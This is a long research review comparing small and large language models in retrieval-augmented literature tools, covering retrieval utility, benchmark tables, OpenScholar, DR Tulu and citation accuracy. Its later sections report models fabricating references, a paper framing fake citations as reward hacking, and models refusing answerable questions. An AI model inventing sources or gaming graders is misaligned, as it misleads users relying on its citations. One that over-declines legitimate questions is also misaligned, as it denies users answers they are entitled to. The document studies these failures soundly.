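A relevant passage can also make a model's answer worse. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of a question about who won the most NBA MVP awards. Without any text, the model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. It then received a passage that described a player who had won the award "a record six times" but did not name him, and it answered incorrectly. Tian and colleagues define the utility of retrieved text as the score with the text minus the score without it,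 so the utility here was negative.

Better ranking does not stop irrelevant passages from distracting the model. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that irrelevant passages tend to be more distracting when a retriever ranks them highly, and that they reduce accuracy even when the right passage is also present. Better search can still improve answers substantially overall. Tian and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the top two passages from three search systems, each searching a full copy of Wikipedia. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for shared words, was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 when a reranker reordered BM25's results, and 0.48 with an embedding retriever. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so even a model of this size can benefit from better search.

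### Joining facts from several passages

Small models fall further behind when the answer is spread over several passages. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, gave 15 models sets of at least eight documents about invented companies and products. Some of the documents held the evidence and the rest merely looked relevant. These are the English results for three of the models:

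| Correct answers (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting facts from two or three documents | 50 | 58 | 83 |
| Drawing conclusions or calculating | 26 | 61 | 74 |
| Matching different wordings, units and categories | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Reading tables | 32 | 58 | 84 |

The test has only 54 questions of these kinds, so small differences mean little, but the 8B model scores much lower in every row. In one question, a company ranked second in 2025, up one place from the year before. Smaller models found both facts but failed to work out that the company had been third in 2024. This fits the earlier ClimbMix results, where Qwen 3.5 9B found most of the facts it needed to count or compare but often got the answer wrong.

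Almost every model failed when Itai and colleagues split a long table into pieces and shuffled them, even though each piece repeated the column headings. Literature tools also split papers into passages, and a trial's main results are often in a table. Keeping tables whole would help models of any size.

### Answers lost between search and model

Sometimes a tool retrieves the right document but cuts out the answer before the model can read it. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) studied this with a limit of 160 tokens of evidence per question. The usual method adds the highest-ranked snippets until it reaches the limit, so it may keep two that repeat each other and leave out the one with the answer.

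Bala examined HotpotQA questions for which the search had found every document needed. In 27% of cases, the answer did not appear word for word in the text that reached the model, though some of these texts may have expressed it in other words. A 3B model's exact-match score was 50% when the answer was in its input and 11% when it was not. A standard recall score counts both situations as successful retrieval. In the accuracy formula from the previous section, $r$ should therefore be the chance that the evidence reaches the model's input, which can be well below the chance that the search finds it.

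Bala then tried a selection method that favours snippets which cover new parts of the question and come from different documents, relative to their length. It raised the 3B model's F1 from 0.40 to 0.45. It also beat the usual method by 0.04 to 0.07 with 7B, 14B and 32B models, so good selection still helped larger models. A tool that shortened the same text by deleting individual words lowered F1 to 0.33, because it often deleted part of the answer. A simpler set of hand-written selection rules did about as well as Bala's method in most tests.

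The 160-token limit is far tighter than Scholar QA's, so the 27% figure does not apply to literature tools. But the short previews in BrowseComp-Plus caused the same problem on a smaller share of questions.

### Training small models to read

Models of the same size can differ in how well they use the text they are given. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3 7B, one of which was trained to reason at length before answering. That version scored 12.6 points higher on questions that required reasoning about invented facts.

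Developers can also train a model on retrieved text. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that long, noisy inputs hurt smaller models more, and that further training made them better at answering from several scientific documents when some of the text was irrelevant. *The Distracting Effect* describes how to collect misleading passages and train models on them. Ai2 used the same approach to train AstaBrief-8B. In all these cases, the improvement comes from changing the language model, but the model stays small.

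### Text that contradicts the model or other text

Stronger models rarely miss a fact that a short text states plainly. For example, once GPT-6.1 Sol received the right documents, it answered nearly all the questions it had missed while searching. Conflicting information is harder, and the results vary widely with how researchers create the conflict.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier experiments. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in a passage, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues supplied fluent, coherent passages, and models followed the text 96% of the time. Strong models are still easy to sway. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly when the task was to use its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the input included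 a plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

A literature tool should usually follow the retrieved text, since a new finding may be what the user wants. But following the text can cause errors when the retrieved paper is wrong and the model had learned the right answer. Models also seem to follow the text less in some of the cases where it is most needed. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that retrieved text changes their answers least on facts that change over time or that people dispute.

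What a model learned in training can affect how well it reads a text, even when it does not repeat a memorised answer. All nine models in *MemoReason* did worse on the invented documents than on the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose by almost 80%. Yet only 1% to 3% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented facts were the true answers from the original article. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to reason about, so papers on new compounds or little-known places may be slightly harder for a model than its scores on well-known topics suggest.

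Retrieved papers may also contradict each other. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts label kinds of disagreement between search results and found that models often handled them badly. Asking a model to first consider whether its sources conflict improved the answers considerably, but many were still inadequate.

### Noticing that the evidence is missing

Models easily notice when passages have nothing to do with the question. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) tested this with five irrelevant documents per question. GPT-5 nano recognised the problem in 94% of cases, and two other models did so in more than 99%.

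Real searches more often return passages on the right topic that lack the fact in question. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) created this situation with the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The models could search only pages from before April 2025, but 300 of the questions were about things the wiki first described later. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The older pages listed armour made of leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the text did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and therefore gave no protection. A literature tool could make the same mistake about a drug newer than its index.

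Across 27 models in 40 configurations, the average share of correct refusals was 17.1% without search and 56.4% with one search. Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but neither larger nor newer models were better at recognising missing evidence. Of the 27 models, 20 had open weights, so the result is weaker evidence about the strongest commercial models.

When a model could ask for up to two further rounds of search, the share of correct refusals fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). In one case, gpt-oss-120B first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Search agents may run dozens of searches per question, which gives them many chances to find a passage about something similar and answer from it.

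Training a model to decline more often can also make it decline questions it could answer. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained this way, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered from the wiki. Some general-purpose models also decline too often. In tests by Itai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining when evidence was missing, but it also declined 26% of the questions for which it had enough evidence, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

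Retrieved text can also stop a model from answering questions it could answer without it. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that small groups can run themselves, reports that three recent open models did worse with five retrieved abstracts than with no text. When the right paper was not among the five, the two Qwen models tended to decline to answer, although they could answer some of the same questions from memory without the abstracts. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, gave no final answer to 162 of 199 questions. For a literature tool, it may be better to decline than to answer without a source, unless the tool labels such answers, as Scholar QA does.

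A separate check can help without changing the model that reads the text. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. Joren and colleagues had a second language model judge whether the text was sufficient, and combined that judgment with the first model's confidence to decide when it should answer. Blocking every answer based on insufficient text would also have blocked many correct ones, because the leading models of 2024 got 35% to 62% of those questions right. The combined signal raised the proportion of the model's answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, and the method works with commercial models whose weights are not public.

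## Can good retrieval make up for a smaller model?

Small models make more mistakes than large ones when both read the same text. But the makers of a literature tool can spend their money on better search instead of a larger model, so the useful comparison for them is between a small model with good search and a large model with little or no search.

### Trading model size for documents

Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, measured this trade on short factual questions. They took five models from one family, Qwen3, and gave each the eight best passages from a search. The search method stayed the same while the collection grew from 22 million to 264 million web pages. On Natural Questions, the models gave these shares of exactly matching answers:

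| Pages searched | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 16.7% | 23.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 32.5% |
| 44 million | 19.5% | 28.3% | 32.3% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| 110 million | 22.8% | 30.2% | 34.4% | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| 264 million | 25.1% | 31.3% | 34.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |

With twice as many pages to search, the 4B model did better than the 8B model and almost as well as the 14B model. The smallest model needed six to ten times as many pages to match the next size up, depending on the question set. Beyond about 110 million pages, adding more pages did little to improve any model's results.

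More pages helped because the retrieved passages contained the answer more often. Ning and colleagues compared how often the passages contained the answer with how often a model solved a question it had missed without search. The ratio hardly changed as the collection grew, and it was no higher for the 14B model than for the 4B model. In the formula from the second section, $r$ rose and $a$ stayed about the same. Even with the smallest collection, the models solved 16% to 21% of the questions they had missed without search, compared with at most 8% in Pandey's ordinary searches, which used a far smaller collection.

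The larger models also gained from the extra pages. The 14B model led the 4B model by 4.0 points with the smallest collection and still led by 2.8 points with the largest. A small model can therefore match a larger one by searching more documents, but mostly when the larger one runs without the extra documents.

### How OpenScholar works

OpenScholar applies the same idea to research questions that need several papers and a long answer. Researchers at Ai2, the University of Washington and other institutions released it in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in February 2026. Scholar QA later grew out of it, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

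The system searches 45 million open-access papers, split into more than 230 million passages of about 250 words. An embedding search picks 100 of these passages, and Semantic Scholar and a web search restricted to academic sites supply further papers. A cross-encoder then reranks everything, and the language model receives the top ten passages. The embedding network and the cross-encoder are small, with 110 million and 340 million weights, and the researchers trained both on scientific text. To train the cross-encoder, they had Llama 3 70B write questions and grade how relevant passages were to each question.

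The model next writes a draft and up to three comments on it. For example, a comment might point out that the draft covers only one type of experiment. If something is missing, the model also writes a new query, and the system searches again. The model revises the draft once for each comment. Finally, it looks for claims that still need a source and adds citations from the retrieved passages.

This process works with any capable language model, but the researchers also trained a small one for it. They had Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost nine times as large, write questions based on 10,000 paper abstracts and answer them with the full pipeline. They kept only the answers that the same model rated highly. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the drafts, comments and revisions, mixed with an equal share of general material, to produce OpenScholar-8B.

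### The margins over GPT-4o and PaperQA2

To test the system, the researchers built ScholarQABench, which has 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. According to the *Nature* abstract, reprinted by Price (2026) in *Journal Article*, OpenScholar-8B beat GPT-4o by 6.1 percentage points in correctness and PaperQA2, another literature system, by 5.5. The results table in the 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, gives scores of 51.1 for OpenScholar-8B, 45.0 for GPT-4o and 45.6 for PaperQA2.

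The margins come from only 100 computer science questions. Most of the other questions had no expert-written reference answers, so the researchers used them only to score citations. For each of the 100, experts listed the points a good answer should contain, 4.4 on average. These points made up 60% of the score, and length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts made up the other 40%. A language model did the grading. GPT-4o worked without search in this comparison, so it was likely to lose marks for its citations even if its answers were otherwise correct.

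The preprint also gives scores for each model with and without search, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Correctness on the 100 questions | No search | Retrieved passages only | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | 46.7 | 51.1 (after training) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 |

With only retrieved passages added, the untrained 8B model scored higher than GPT-4o did without search. But the same passages helped GPT-4o more, and its lead over the 8B model grew from 3.1 points without them to 5.7. GPT-4o with only the passages also scored higher than OpenScholar-8B with the full pipeline.

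PaperQA2 had search and used GPT-4o to rank, summarise and answer, but it scored 12 points lower than OpenScholar's pipeline with the same model. Pipeline design can therefore matter as much as a large change of model. However, the comparison may be unfair to PaperQA2 because the researchers could give it only openly available papers.

### Which parts of the pipeline mattered

The researchers removed one part at a time and measured the change. Each cell gives correctness, then citation F1, which combines the share of claims with adequate citations and the share of citations that support their claims.

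| Part removed | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 / 47.9 | 57.7 / 39.5 |
| Reranking | 49.6 / 28.2 | 52.4 / 22.9 |
| Self-feedback | 51.1 / 50.2 | 55.1 / 31.0 |
| Citation check | 49.3 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 30.6 |
| Training of the 8B model | 49.4 / 42.3 | – |

The 8B model's special training probably wasn't the only reason it beat GPT-4o without search. With the ordinary Llama model (last row), the pipeline still scored 49.4, which is 4.4 points above GPT-4o without search and keeps about two thirds of the published margin. Differences of two points on 100 questions could be partly chance, though.

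Reranking mattered most for citations. Self-feedback helped GPT-4o but barely helped the 8B model. It may have been worse at criticising its own drafts, or it may have already learned to write better first drafts from the revised answers in its training data.

Search also solved the problem of invented references, which a larger model barely reduced. Without search, GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its references, according to the *Nature* abstract. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) quotes a range of 78–98% from the full article for models without search, with the worst rates in biomedicine. In the preprint, the invented share in computer science was 92% for Llama 3.1 8B and 79% for GPT-4o. OpenScholar-8B invented none in either field. It cites numbered passages from its input, so it doesn't need to recall titles.

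### What the experts preferred

Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with answers that other experts had spent about an hour writing. They preferred the system's answer to the expert's 51% of the time for OpenScholar-8B, 32% for GPT-4o alone, and 70% for OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Adding OpenScholar's pipeline to GPT-4o raised this rate by 38 percentage points, while replacing the 8B model with GPT-4o inside the pipeline raised it by 19.

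Search and model size improved different qualities. In the preprint, the experts rated answers from 1 to 5:

| | Coverage | Organisation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 4.06 | 4.63 | 4.50 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 4.30 | 3.82 | 4.00 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 4.38 | 4.47 | 4.30 |

The small model with search covered more of the literature than GPT-4o alone, but it organised the material less well and strayed from the question more often.

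Length may have influenced the preferences. The two OpenScholar versions wrote 706 and 1,447 words on average, against 424 for the experts. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten 50 answers from the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to about 333 words. The judges still preferred these to the human answers, or rated them equal, in 75% of cases. The researchers did not run this check on the 8B model, whose 51% was much closer to even.

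### Newer models and a trained successor

GPT-4o was an old model by the time the *Nature* article appeared. Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, calls it "a deprecated model that no one uses anymore" and notes that nobody had compared OpenScholar with newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Price also quotes a *Nature* news report that AI companies had added similar search methods to their own models since the preprint, with much better accuracy. OpenScholar's margin over GPT-4o therefore doesn't show how it compares with current commercial tools.

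Its successor, DR Tulu (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), is a search agent built on Qwen3-8B that chooses between searching papers, searching the web and opening pages. It was first trained to imitate 16,000 research sessions by GPT-5. It then practised on open-ended questions, with rewards for answers that met a list of criteria. A language model wrote these criteria from search results and added more as the answers improved.

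They tested it on ScholarQA-CS2, a revised version of the computer science test that now belongs to Ai2's AstaBench, and on three tests beyond computer science:

| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| The same after imitating GPT-5 | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| The same after both stages (DR Tulu) | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
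| GPT-5, DR Tulu's search tools | 61.1 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5, OpenAI's search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 |

The first three rows use the same search tools and a model of the same size, so the 31-point gain on ScholarQA-CS2 came from training. Before that training, the 8B model was far behind GPT-5 on three of the four tests, even with good search tools. After training, it was well ahead on the literature test and within 7 points of GPT-5 with OpenAI's search on the others. It also cost about $0.0018 per literature question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's Deep Research.

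Some of the gain may reflect practice with this style of grading, because language models score the test answers against lists of criteria, as they did in training. The small model's success also depended on GPT-5, which supplied the sessions it imitated. A large model mattered less in the second stage. When Shao and colleagues replaced the OpenAI models that wrote and applied the criteria with the untrained Qwen3-8B, the average score after 1,000 training steps was only 1.3 points lower.

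### When the search is poor

OpenScholar's small model had a very large collection to draw on. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, by Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, describes a more modest system that searches 165,000 papers, mostly in computer science and physics, and has no reranker. A classifier first sorts requests by type. The system then uses a passage search for general questions, the full paper for summaries, and a database for facts such as an author's affiliation. The database should be more reliable for such facts than any language model, but Kelber and colleagues did not test this part.

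The experiments compared Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and included a version of the 3B model trained on OpenScholar's data. The first three rows show results on 108 ScholarQABench questions that require several papers to answer, with a language model rating the answers from 1 to 5. The other rows show results on PubMedQA, whose questions about biomedical studies have answers such as yes or no.

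| Task | 3B | 8B | 3B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several papers, no search (rating) | 4.19 | 4.32 | – |
| Several papers, with search (rating) | 3.72 | 4.04 | 3.98 |
| Several papers, with search (citation F1) | 17.7% | 24.9% | 23.9% |
| PubMedQA, no text | 64.4% | 64.8% | 60.6% |
| PubMedQA, with search | 49.1% | 45.9% | 58.0% |
| PubMedQA, correct abstract supplied | 62.4% | 75.6% | 62.8% |

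Search lowered the ratings of both untrained models on questions about several papers, but without search their answers had no usable citations. Training brought the 3B model close to the untrained 8B model. On PubMedQA, search did more harm, because the collection it searched contains physics and computer science papers and rarely has the right biomedical study.

On PubMedQA, the larger 8B model did better than the smaller one only when it had the correct abstract, which gave it a 13-point lead. Without any text, the two models were equal. Kelber and colleagues conclude that retrieval and model size are complementary, not interchangeable, which fits the accuracy formula.

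Comparing the two studies shows most clearly how much search affects scores. On PubMedQA, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.2% with passages from OpenScholar's 45 million papers and 45.9% with passages from the smaller collection. The prompts also differed, but the 29-point gap is larger than any Kelber and colleagues found between models.

The 3B and 8B models also wrote one-sentence summaries of papers, a task that needs no search once the tool has the paper. Both scored about 1.2 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 44.9 for an older, specialised summariser. Scores this low suggest a fault in the formatting or scoring, so they are poor evidence about the effect of model size.

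### Retrieving examples of a judgment

In the studies so far, retrieval supplied facts, but it can also supply examples of how people made similar decisions. Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, tested this by having six models sort 1,680 messages to Wysa, a mental-health chatbot, into seven categories, including panic attack, child abuse and no risk. With retrieval, each model also saw similar messages that clinicians had labelled.

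| Model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.3% | 72.7% | +24.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 79.2% | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 82.6% | +6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 82.0% | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.5% | 80.1% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 77.0% | −1.0 |

GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, gained by far the most from the examples. Having more room to improve doesn't fully explain this, because the examples also removed a larger share of its errors (47%) than of Claude Sonnet 4's (27%). The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be chance. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports a similar trend in general language models, where retrieval helped most at 30 million weights and much less by 3 billion.

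Retrieval narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 30 points to 10. With retrieved examples, GPT-4.1 nano overtook only one of the five other models working without examples. Its recall for messages about child abuse rose from 2.7% to only 50.0%. Gupta and colleagues all work for Wysa. Their task, sorting short messages, also differs greatly from reading papers. The closest task in a literature tool is probably screening, or deciding which papers belong in a review. A tool could retrieve the same reviewers' earlier decisions to help with this.

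### Which tasks allow the substitution?

ScholarQABench includes both short and long tasks, so it can show where search closes the gap between models. Besides PubMedQA, it uses SciFact, in which a model must decide whether a biomedical claim is true or false. The preprint's scores give GPT-4o these leads over the untrained Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | GPT-4o's lead without search | GPT-4o's lead with the same search |
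|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, yes or no | 4.3 points | −0.1 points |
| SciFact, true or false | 11.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Computer science questions, long answers | 3.1 points | 5.7 points |

For the two short tasks, retrieval made up for most of what the small model lacked, because a larger model adds little once a passage reports the result. On the long questions, both models again received the same passages, but GPT-4o used them better, and retrieval widened its lead.

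A small model with a large, well-ranked collection is therefore a reasonable choice for finding a stated result, checking a simple claim or giving a short answer with its source. Retrieval makes up less for a small model's limits when the answer requires choosing among many findings, organising them or drawing a conclusion that no passage states. Training the model for the task can close part of the gap, as DR Tulu's scores show, but that means improving the model.

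Even after such training, a small model can miss the main point of a hard question. In Ai2's *DR Tulu* (2025), Shao and colleagues worked with medical experts to write 47 questions about 24 gene variants that cause rare diseases, including whether a particular type of gene therapy might suit them. DR Tulu did about as well as systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at backing its claims with sources, but its reports contained fewer of the key facts the experts were looking for. The paper attributes this to the underlying model's capacity.

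## Does retrieval stop false citations?

OpenScholar's small model invented no references in its tests, but a reference to a real paper can still be wrong. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. In research, the third question is roughly whether the paper is the right one to cite.

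In a made-up example, a tool writes that spaceflight does not raise astronauts' risk of dying from cancer, and cites a 2012 paper called "Cancer deaths among astronauts". The citation passes the first test because an index lists the paper. It fails the second because the researchers found only that astronauts died of cancer less often than the general population. Astronauts are unusually fit, so this comparison can't show whether spaceflight raises their risk. The citation would pass the second test if the tool reported only what the researchers found. It could still fail the third if, say, a 2020 study had followed the same astronauts for longer and compared them with equally fit people who never flew.

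A program can answer the first question by looking up the title or identifier in an index, and the result is the same whichever model wrote the reference. Answering the second requires reading the paper and comparing it with the sentence that cites it. Answering the third requires knowing what else researchers have published on the topic and which of that work they now trust.

### Citing from memory

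Without search, even the newest models often invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. A program then looked for each title the models gave in four indexes. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

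These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 passages were published with an invented reference. It may be hard to name a real paper that fits such a passage.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. For every developer that supplied models of several sizes, the smallest model named the fewest real papers.

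Naming a real paper is also easier than describing it correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses. Opus listed these papers' authors correctly 79% of the time, and Sonnet 29%. Models typically got the first author right and made up the others. Topaz and colleagues suggest that a tool should take the whole record from a database, so that the model has nothing to fill in.

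Lack of knowledge may not be the only cause of false citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that training rewards answers that look well supported, and that an invented reference looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check it. If this is an important cause, larger models' greater knowledge of papers will not by itself stop them from inventing references.

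### Citing with search

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots with online search to find literature for eight research projects, then checked every reference that the project's expert had not found.

| System | References checked | Invented | Real paper, wrong details | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
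| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 306 | 21 | 228 | 57 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 196 | 1 | 149 | 46 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 139 | 0 | 31 | 108 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 (one project) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The first three systems date from mid-2025 and the last from July 2026. Hell and colleagues think the improvement probably reflects better use of search and more checking, not just a better language model.

Making search available does not always help. In *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models listed references in 40 areas of computer science. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% of the references were invented, and switching on search did not consistently lower the rate. One possible reason is that models don't always use search when they have it. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental-health questions, GPT-5.4-mini searched on only 50.3% of requests and cited nothing in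 the rest.

A model that searches may still cite a false link. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems with search. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses had neither a working page nor a copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so those pages had probably never existed. The rate was 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 3.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent cites only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect either system.

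Tools that enforce such a rule seem to prevent invented references even with weak models. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a writing system that restricts the model to a list of checked references. None of the 168 distinct citations in its drafts were invented, whether the model was GPT-4o-mini or the much stronger GPT-5.2. The researchers also included 90 subtopics for which the system had no evidence. The models marked 88 of these as gaps with the restriction and none without it. When unrestricted, GPT-4o-mini covered all 60 of its subtopics in confident prose without citations.

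*MuninAI* reports a similar result for three small open models. Researchers asked the models about 100 nonexistent papers, referring to 80 of them by a false identifier, and no model invented a citation to the system's own collection.

### Does the paper support the sentence?

Retrieval does much less for the second test. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the 2025 study SourceCheckup found that working links did not ensure fully supported medical answers, even when the model used retrieval. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found the same with newer models. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on research questions. A program extracted each cited claim and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and supported the claim. These are some of the results:

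| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer or larger models did not reliably cite better. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. Haiku 4.5, a small model, did better than Opus 4.6 and both GPT models.

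The scoring was strict, so the share of claims that were false is probably much lower than the last column suggests. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. In at least the topic check, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which in a scientific paper may not extend beyond the introduction. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which supplied some of the questions, has its own test of whether pages support the claims, and Rao and colleagues report results of 78% to 94% on it. The systems differed too, but a gap this large suggests that the method of checking strongly affects the rate.

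Comparing short and long searches is more informative, because claims were checked the same way in both. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. On BrowseComp-Plus, models that searched more tended to find more evidence and answer more accurately. But those questions have short answers, while a model writing a report has to keep track of which source each claim came from, across many sources.

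In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where mistakes arise in three open deep-research systems. In each system, several agents pass notes to one another, and a lead agent writes or assembles the final report. The researchers compared sampled sentences with the input of the agent that wrote them. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In the AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

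Many of these mistakes were in the citation rather than the content. AI-Q's lead agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of its errors were statements that its input did not support. In the rest, the input supported the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the agent relied on an unsourced note. Model strength also mattered. A third system, TrajectoryKit, ran entirely on the small gpt-oss-20b. Its lead agent made mistakes in 92.5% of sentences, compared with 31% and 17% for the lead agents in the other two systems.

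### Is it the right paper?

For the third test, researchers usually compare a model's choice with a human expert's. Onweller and colleagues cite two earlier results on CiteME, which tests whether a system can identify the paper a passage refers to. Language models got 4% to 18% right, while CiteGuard, which uses retrieval to check its choices, got 68%. So search can help considerably when there is one intended paper.

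Experts and tools agree much less on which papers a whole project needs. In the physics study, the eight experts selected 194 papers, and none of the three systems from 2025 found more than 18 of them. The experts judged 48% of Gemini's suggestions irrelevant, compared with 13% for ChatGPT Deep Research. They also accepted more than 100 papers from each system that they had missed themselves, so low overlap does not mean the tools' other suggestions were wrong. The tools tended to suggest papers that closely matched the project's keywords, while the experts also chose foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields.

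Models also seem to cite opposing papers less often than human authors do. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 by having it fill in missing citations in real papers. The researchers chose the citations so that a third of the originals contrasted with the citing paper's own claims or results. Only 10.9% of GPT-5.1's choices contrasted in this way when it worked from memory, and 10.2% when it used live search. A search tool can return an opposing paper, but the model still has to identify when the text needs one.

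### Automatic checks

Looking up a reference in an index is more reliable than asking a model whether it exists. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked them to judge whether each was valid with search switched on. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Their own lookup program compares titles with several databases. People checked 400 references that the program had accepted and 400 that it had rejected, and found that it was right about 100% of the accepted references and 98% of the rejected ones.

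After a lookup, a model may still have to act on the result. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the small GPT-5 nano it was still 7.5%, because the model kept suggesting addresses that the tool had already flagged. Developers could avoid this by having a program delete dead links automatically.

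Quoting the supporting passage makes the second test easier. A program can confirm that the quote appears word for word in the paper, and a reader can compare it with the claim in seconds. The quote can still mislead if it leaves out important context. Hirsch and colleagues found this problem in about 4% to 6% of extracted snippets. They also replaced the agents' notes with raw snippets and told the lead agent not to use unsourced information, which together raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%.

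A tool can also have a model compare each claim with its source. The success of this check depends most on the strength of the model, which must detect, for example, that a comparison with the general population is weak evidence of the effect of spaceflight. Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as the checker and compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 50 sentences. In 76% of cases, the model and the people agreed on whether there was an error and, if so, on its exact type.

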